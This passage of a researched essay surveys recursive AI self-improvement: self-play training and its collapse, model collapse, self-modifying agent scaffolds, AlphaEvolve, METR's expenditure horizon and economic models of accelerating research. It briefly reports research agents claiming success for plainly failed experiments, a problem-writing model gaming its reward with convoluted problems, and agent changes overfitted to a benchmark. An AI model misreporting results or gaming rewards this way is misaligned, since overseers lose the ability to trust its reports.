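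In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for ten rounds and found that the model ended well below where it had started. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the questions, the share that were valid fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. The rest had flaws such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. R-Zero's filter made this worse, because it keeps questions on which the Solver's answers partly disagree, and flawed questions tend to produce disagreement. Only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. The Challenger had also learned to ask the same few questions in different words. Three types of question made up 60 per cent of a sample, and the penalty for repetition compared wording, so it treated the largest type as 22 different groups.

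Li and colleagues then tested whether the bad questions did harm. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them flawed, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the flawed ones. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 per cent, and the other scored 46.5. Their method, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to recognise invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. R-Quest kept its gains for ten rounds, but the examples that taught the Solver to recognise bad questions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and R-Quest added a few of them back into the training data every round.

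Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, kept an outside check and also increased the supply of problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote Lua programs and predicted what they would print. If it mispredicted a program's output at least once in four tries, the program joined a growing pool, with the interpreter's real output as the answer. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool and added twice as many new programs as the round before. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that handles images and text trained for five rounds without outside data.

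| System | Test | Score at the start | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues) | Maths | 42.6% | 48.1, 48.4, 49.1 and 46.5% after rounds one to four |
| R-Zero (rerun by Li and colleagues) | Maths | 46.2% | 49.1% after round three, 34.6% after round ten |
| R-Quest (Li and colleagues) | Maths | 46.2% | Above 49.1% after every round, 51.9% after round ten |
| Lua programs (Schröder) | Predicting output | 8.3% | 8.7, 13.8 and 16.7% after rounds one to three |
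| MM-Zero | Visual maths | 50.7% | 54.1% after round three, 56.6% after round five |

R-Quest avoided the collapse but still levelled off. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6 per cent, and the next five added only 0.3 points. Schröder's model gained 5.0 points in the second round and 2.9 in the third, even though the third round added twice as many programs. The gain per hundred new programs fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.2.

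MM-Zero is the exception. It gained about 1.1 points per round over the first three rounds and 1.25 over the next two, if both averages cover the same tests. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where models trained themselves to use software tools, the smaller ones usually peaked around the third round, while a model with 3 billion weights was still improving after five. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports gains that levelled off after the third of six rounds. Five rounds are too few to show that MM-Zero's gains won't level off too, especially as larger models seem to peak later.

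### Where new information enters

In Schröder's experiment, new information comes from the interpreter. The model cannot predict what some of its programs will print, and running them supplies the answer. It can therefore learn from problems it has never solved, which is impossible with a method that only rewards success.

Search adds information in another way. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaZero's search does a little of that computation before each move, and training stores the result in the network. Drawing many samples from a language model and keeping a proof that passes a checker uses computation in a similar way, and it depends just as heavily on the checker.

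R-Zero receives almost no outside information after the start. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70 per cent of questions. Rewarding that answer makes it steadily more likely, so accuracy on a single try tends towards 70 per cent, the score a majority vote would have reached before any training. On the other 30 per cent of questions, the same training makes the model more certain of a wrong answer. This effect is what He et al. call sharpening, and they showed mathematically that rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, all lead to it. In their experiments, performance under such rewards rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model.

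The paper reports better results when the model checked its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. Performance kept improving without the later collapse, though the paper describes the evidence as preliminary.

Outside text can also supply information. SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), has a model write study notes on a passage, train on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. SEAL is unusual because it rewards notes for how much they improve the answers, so the model learns to write better training data, though the facts still come from the passage. Accuracy rose from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

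*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites research in which a self-play system usually collapses unless something controls what enters the training data and something ties the reward to reality.

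### Model collapse

"Model collapse" usually refers to the degradation that builds up over generations when each model is trained on the previous one's output. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced text about jackrabbits.

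When each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's output, rare patterns disappear first. Suppose an idiom appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each generation is trained on 1,000 sentences from the last. The chance that a sample doesn't contain the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model trained without the idiom is unlikely to produce it, so later generations will probably not learn it either. Each generation loses more rare patterns and adds errors of its own.

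Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this result depends on discarding old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to all the earlier data. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, each generation makes up a smaller share of the pool, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share. These contributions add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value. Experiments with language and image models showed the same difference.

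The reply seems right about the usual situation, since developers rarely delete the human text they already have. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. But the bound only limits how much worse a model gets. The synthetic data in both papers is unfiltered, so there is no reason to expect it to make the model better than the original.

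R-Zero declined partly because its questions lost variety, much as text does in model collapse. But it also trained on increasingly wrong answers, and keeping old data would not have corrected them. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that a system can pass a test of variety within each batch while repeating the same kinds of question from round to round.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even with a perfect check, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. Researchers therefore dispute whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

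Suppose a model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in one of every hundred. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 25.5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A. Its average pass@256 has therefore fallen from about 96 to 50 per cent.

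Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find, and made them lose some others. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve, which fits the view that new information has to come from outside the model.

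*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result by training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The training also included measures to keep the model's answers varied. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some maths tests, where it was already strong, pass@k at large k did not improve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

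Pass@k can overstate or understate a model's ability. With enough attempts, a model can score by luck. The answers in AIME, an American maths competition that many of these papers use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. A model can also fail repeatedly on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing 64 times in a row. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) collected 197 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each after reinforcement learning had stopped helping. A procedure that steered the model's attempts over at most four rounds produced verified solutions to 147 of them.

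Formal proofs are a better test, because a model can't pass a proof checker by guessing the right number. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 problems in the proof language Lean. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of them. A version that also wrote easier problems related to the unsolved ones solved almost 10 per cent of those 1,346. It had generated 8 million attempts by then and the ordinary version 4 million, so extra compute may account for some of the difference. But the self-written problems also raised the solve rate at equal compute.

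This result suggests the two sides are partly describing the same process at different scales. Suppose a proof needs three steps, and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. The proof then succeeds once in a thousand tries. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50 per cent, the proof succeeds one time in eight. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, yet it now solves a problem that was practically out of reach.

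Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest systems have since found results that were new to everyone. Genewein and colleagues mention one example, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Such results show that a complete AI system can do new things, but not how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, the original training on text or the scale of the search.

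### Why the gains tend to a limit

Training on self-generated data passes the first two of the three tests because the model keeps the new weights. It passes the third only if the improved model is better at making the next improvement.

To test this, Schröder had the original model write and attempt all 2,100 programs, then trained once on the result. This reached 14.6 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent when each round's improved model chose the next programs. So at least 6.3 of the 8.4 points gained did not depend on feedback from the improved models. The other 2.1 points may come from that feedback, but the difference was too small to be sure. Schröder concludes that the process is recursive in structure, but that the experiment shows neither a benefit from the recursion nor a rising rate of improvement. The same approach brought no gain on tasks in real code repositories, or for an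 agent with 27 billion weights.

This is probably because the verifier, the training method and the kind of problem stay fixed. A better model makes fewer mistakes for the verifier to correct. By Schröder's third round, the model failed on about half of the programs it proposed, down from around nine in ten.

Bailey and colleagues estimated where their system would end up. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the number of attempts generated, C, with the curve

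R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the share at the start and A is the limit. C_mid is the number of attempts the model needs to make half of its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve bends. If B is 1, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes nine times as many attempts as reaching half, and reaching 99 per cent takes 99 times as many. The fitted limit was 67.1 per cent, which was 7 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning but would still leave a third of the problems unsolved. A curve of this shape has a limit by construction, so the fit cannot prove that one exists, but leaving out the last 30 per cent of the run barely changed the estimate.

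A developer who spends ten times as much on training a model on data it generated may still see a burst of progress, but it will fade unless the limit on what this training can achieve rises.

The limit could move if the system improved the parts that now stay fixed. Bailey and colleagues already train the model that writes the problems. Freezing that model made the results worse, because the solver soon mastered every problem it could write. When they trained it without supervision, it learned to write long, convoluted statements that were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little. They prevented this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each problem for relevance and clarity. The Guide stays frozen, and they expect it would have to learn which problems help the solver before the method could solve the hardest problems.

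Outside formal maths, a model would have to create whole training environments. A coding environment needs a task and tests that check whether a program is correct, while a robotics environment needs a goal, a simulation and a way to score success. A stronger model might write tests that catch subtler bugs, which would make its successor's training harder. The tests would have to stay correct as the tasks got harder, because a model trained against faulty tests can learn to write incorrect programs that pass them. Each generation of environments would also have to improve the model enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding anything new for it to learn.

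R-Quest is a small example of a filter that improves along with the model. Over ten rounds, the Solver's accuracy at telling valid questions from invalid ones rose from 64.8 to 72.9 per cent, and a version with a frozen judge did worse at maths. So the better filter helped, but the maths scores still levelled off.

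## AI systems that rewrite their own code or training methods

Other systems change parts of themselves, and the mildest case is an agent that keeps notes. Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, end each session by logging the work it had finished, its decisions and the files it had changed (*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, 2026). The logs helped later sessions keep track of earlier work, but managing the growing number of files became a problem.

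Notes outlast the task, so they pass the second test. But if an agent records which version of a library works, the note might save it an hour on every later project without improving the notes it writes next. Only a note about how to work or how to learn could make the agent better at writing notes.

### Programs that improve their own scaffold

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. The improver is itself code, so they ran it on its own source. They scored each candidate improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced on a test problem. The best candidate replaced the old improver and was then run on itself. The process did not change GPT-4, the language model the improver called.

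The test problem was to find a hidden rule in strings of ones and zeros when some of the labels were wrong. Average performance rose over three rounds, as GPT-4 devised strategies such as keeping several good solutions at once. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a type of SAT problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on the problem of assigning facilities to locations.

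The same procedure improved performance with another model but lowered average performance with GPT-3.5, where only 12 per cent of runs gained 3 per cent or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the procedure then used the damaged improver to produce the next one.

Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also point out that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. To find out whether it has, one has to compare the system with a version in which the original improver makes every change.

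*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a frozen model and given two simple tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another model reads the logs of that agent's failures and proposes one new feature. The agent adds the feature to its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

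After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. Its new features included a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting it, and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, the score reached 39 per cent. So 19 points of the 30-point gain did not depend on having improved agents make the modifications.

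The other 11 points are better evidence of recursion than anything in the self-training experiments. On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the gap was similar, at 38 against 28 per cent. Of the new versions written by the improved agents, 51 per cent could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent of those written by the original agent. But a full run cost about $22,000 and the comparison run about $10,000, so extra computation may explain part of the difference.

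Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the best agents' scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
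| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold helped a newer Claude model more than the one it evolved with. But on Polyglot, changes that doubled o3-mini's score added little more than one point to the scores of the two Claude models. A scaffold partly makes up for a particular model's weaknesses, so it can lose some of its value when a better model replaces that one.

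The system also could not edit its own search procedure, and its results depended heavily on that procedure. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and kept only the latest agent, the SWE-bench score reached just 23 per cent. Later systems can edit more of the loop. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can change how they modify themselves. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the productivity of whole family lines of agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It does this because the agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants.

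### AlphaEvolve and the size of a gain

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can improve how models are trained. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how language models then propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that the models draw on for later proposals.

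AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). A kernel is a small program that carries out a core calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper.

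Training as a whole speeds up by much less than 23 per cent, because a kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If it takes up 5 per cent of that time, making it 23 per cent faster shortens training by a little under 1 per cent.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent cut is worth about three days of progress. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, or by 1 per cent every 365 × ln(1/0.99)/ln 3 days. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which makes a 1 per cent cut worth about four days.

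The feedback effect is even smaller. Suppose Google puts the saved compute back into training, and the slightly better Gemini helps AlphaEvolve find savings that are 1 per cent larger. The next cut is then 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. At the tripling rate, that extra hundredth of a percentage point equals about 48 minutes of ordinary progress, so the loop exists but is far too weak to matter by itself.

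A system that found a new 1 per cent cut every week would contribute almost six months' worth of ordinary progress each year. It would need a steady supply of possible cuts and of problems with a reliable evaluator. People still do much of the work of setting up these problems and evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical discovery with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

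### Agents that speed up small training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. AI agents have recently set a few of the records. In one case, an AI system replaced loops with faster library calls and cut the time by about 1.2 per cent.

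In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on a similar problem, in a project called autoresearch. Over two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together and cut training time by 11 per cent. On the tripling assumption, that equals more than five weeks of progress. Most of the changes were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy said they were real but not yet groundbreaking research.

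These agents do not improve themselves directly, because a faster way to train a tiny model does not change the much larger model that powers the agent. The agent benefits only if the method also works at large scale and a developer adopts it. This happened with Muon, a method for updating weights that people discovered through the speedrun. It cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers then used it to train very large models such as Kimi K2. Gains from replacing slow loops in one program are less likely to spread this way.

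### Easy gains first

An agent that gains 11 per cent in two days will probably not gain fifteen times as much in a month. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with an apple tree. The agent is a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree but cost more. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents. r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending yields apples. The first term counts the low apples that both people and agents can pick, and the second counts the high ones that only people can pick.

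Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the possible improvements. For each $1,000 spent, people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements, while the agent finds about 63 per cent of those remaining within its reach (r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1). With $1,000 each, the agent finds 19 per cent of all improvements and people find about 10 per cent. At about $3,400 each, both find 29 per cent. If both budgets then double, people reach 50 per cent, but the agent reaches only 30 per cent.

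In this model, a company should first use the agent and then go back to paying people, who make proportional progress at the same rate as before. The agent causes a one-off jump, and a more capable model causes another by raising λ. In practice, progress may look smoother, because new models arrive often and human discoveries can give agents new improvements to find.

The model can also describe self-improvement if the agent's reach grows with the number of apples it picks. Suppose picking 10 apples extends its reach enough to expose 8 more, which in turn expose 6.4, and so on. The total approaches 50 and the process fades. If 10 apples exposed 12, each round would be larger than the last. Cunningham and Shetty write the condition for this growth as f(λ)β > 1, where f(λ) is how densely apples grow at the edge of the agent's reach and β is how much each apple extends it. The product f(λ)β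 plays the same role as k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, in Yudkowsky's reactor.

The model fits several findings. On benchmarks for making code faster, agents find surface-level speed-ups but miss new algorithms. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) adds that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. However, in the model an apple is low if an agent can reach it, so the model cannot predict how many low apples there are, and their number has to be measured.

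### What the same money buys

In July 2026, METR proposed such a measure, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on the same problem. In the example above, the horizon is $3,400. The agent makes more progress than people with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8 per cent, took them about 142 hours. From these interviews and a model's estimates for other records, METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then had six models try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run could use 32 chips and spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments.

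METR reran the agents' solutions many times to exclude lucky measurements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no improvement. GPT-5.5 had achieved a gain of about 1 per cent, with a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, with a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, both horizons would be below $200. If they needed $10,000, the horizons would be $9,400 and $14,400. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, though it doubts a cheaper set-up would have raised the largest gain they reached.

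The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The best change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target, were too closely fitted to the test. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models, so little of it would carry over to the models that run the agents.

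Three things could make the results understate what agents can do. The starting record already included some improvements found by AI, so agents had probably already found some of the easy gains. METR tested agents working alone, not with people. Newer models may also do much better, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) notes that the tests leave out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The newest models METR tested were still gaining from each doubling of their budget, which suggests a gradual slowdown more than a hard limit.

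The horizon exists only if returns fall faster for agents than for people, so that the two curves cross. If agents improve enough, the curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions.

### Research without a single score

Trehan and Chopra tried to automate machine-learning research that, unlike the speedrun, had no single number to show whether a change had helped. Six agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed ideas, planned experiments, judged results and outlined papers, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. People chose which ideas to pursue and ended most of the failed experiments. One of the four attempts succeeded.

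| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Help AI players coordinate with unfamiliar partners | Failed during coding | The agent kept returning to an outdated game library, despite instructions to use another |
| Plan ahead in an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | Training was too slow, so the agent switched to a simpler method. The test was also so easy that the new method and the baseline both did almost perfectly |
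| Train a simulator on the meaning of images instead of their pixels | Failed at evaluation | The plan assumed a fixed set of data, but the baseline method has to gather data as it learns |
| Detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training by checking how much its answers vary | Accepted at a conference | The agent did not notice faulty output until a person stepped in |

The Agents4Science 2025 conference required each paper's first author to be an AI system, and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The successful paper showed that the detection method did not work well, which is a legitimate negative result.

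The agents often reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, partly because the evaluating agent relied on summaries written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. In a research loop, mistakes like this could do the same damage as wrong answers in self-training, because later work would build on false results. Four attempts with 2025 models are weak evidence of how often agents fail now, but they do show how much a system relies on a fixed scoring rule, when it has one, to judge its results.

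AI did most of the work in the successful attempt, but even that attempt did not close a loop, because the paper did not change Gemini, Claude or the agents' instructions. STOP does close a loop, but it automates very little research.

### How strong a closed loop is

The Darwin Gödel Machine passes the third test, at least within its scaffold, because its improved agents are better at making the next improvement. AlphaEvolve completes a longer loop, because its discoveries affect the training of the models it runs on. Neither result implies that progress will accelerate, since a loop can pass the test whether its effect is 48 minutes or six months.

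Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its steps, so one weak step can cancel out a strong one. For example, an agent might become excellent at speeding up small training runs, but its successors would gain little if few of its methods worked on large models. They would also gain little if a cheaper training run made the next model only slightly better at research.

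## When automated research would keep accelerating

Whether a research loop accelerates depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which economists have studied in many older fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate.

### Falling research productivity

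Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so $10 million counts as 100 researchers if the wage is $100,000, even if some of the money paid for equipment. If crop yields grow by 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers and still grow by 2 per cent with 2,000, research productivity has halved.

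The best-known case in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. That growth rate stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. The paper gives detailed figures for this and other fields.

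| What grew | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Time for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7 years |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold | Did not fall |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | Rose 9-fold | Fell 5-fold | 20 years |
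| Years of life saved from breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | Rose 16-fold | Fell 23-fold | 7 years |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 13 years |

Cotton is an exception to the decline in research productivity, but only when the count includes research on pests and weeds. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s, then declined, so ideas in a field may get easier to find for a while. Research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of the listed companies sampled.

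Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that this measure divides each year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises growth over many years and loses value over time. When research is expanding, the measure compares today's growth with more researchers than produced it. But a fixed delay cannot explain the downward trend if research effort grows steadily. For example, if effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year and takes twenty years to affect growth, the measure understates productivity by a factor of 2.3 every year, so the rate of decline stays the same. The objection is stronger where effort grew unevenly, or where much research replaces outdated knowledge.

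Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability, as the expansion of research drew in less able people. If they are right, the historical figures probably overstate the problem for AI, because a developer who runs twice as many copies of a model gets twice as many researchers of the same ability.

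Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that companies now get more patents per unit of R&D than they used to, but that companies' growth has declined after allowing for their patents. Their disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is partly about words. Bloom and colleagues count an improvement of a fixed percentage as one idea, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Bloom and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for a research loop, because an AI company could produce more and more small discoveries each year without its models improving any faster.

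### Why steady growth needs more researchers

The economist Charles Jones, one of the authors of the study, had proposed a model in 1995 that accounts for this pattern. Applied to AI, it treats algorithmic efficiency, A, as the thing that research improves. If L is the amount of research labour, A rises each year by

L^λ × A^(1−β),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is zero, the same team adds the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

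Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this falls as A rises. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a team takes one year to double A. The next doubling takes the same team two years, and the one after that takes four. To double A every year, the team has to double in size every year.

In general, A grows at a constant rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles.

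Bloom and colleagues estimated β assuming that λ is 1. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2, and r is 5. For the US economy, β is 3.4 and r is about 0.3. Chips had the weakest diminishing returns of any field they estimated β for, although research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Chip research productivity fell quickly because the industry kept hiring researchers and so used up the available improvements sooner.

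A steep fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with a strong feedback loop. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers who run on the chips they design left out diminishing returns. Including them, with β at 0.2, the doublings would take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9, and an unlimited number would fit into 42 months, compared with 36 in the original. Real chip progress did not accelerate this way because faster chips did not multiply the number of engineers.

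### When AI supplies the research labour

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. This assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite OpenAI's finding that the two kinds of efficiency grew at nearly the same rate in image recognition, one doubling every 15 months and the other every 16.

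Replacing L with A in the growth rate gives A^λ/A^β, or A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λ). The doubling time shrinks only if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The work gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers are writing them.

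The difference takes time to show. The following table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| All five | 44 | 30 | 23 |

The first two doublings take 13.1 months in the slowing case and 11.2 in the accelerating one. After a year, efficiency has risen 3.6-fold at r = 0.8, 4-fold at r = 1 and 4.5-fold at r = 1.25. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary far more, from about 3-fold to 10-fold, so a company could spend a year in any of these three situations without knowing which.

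The three cases are easy to tell apart by the tenth doubling. Ten doublings take about twelve years at r = 0.8, five years at r = 1 and just under three years at r = 1.25. At r = 1.25, the model implies infinitely many doublings within 46 months, so its assumptions must fail before then.

### Three responses that multiply

The assumption that research labour rises in proportion to efficiency is convenient but too simple. A model that is twice as cheap to train might be only slightly better at research, and people or experiments might still limit how much a better model can contribute. Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption with two quantities that researchers could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

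returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

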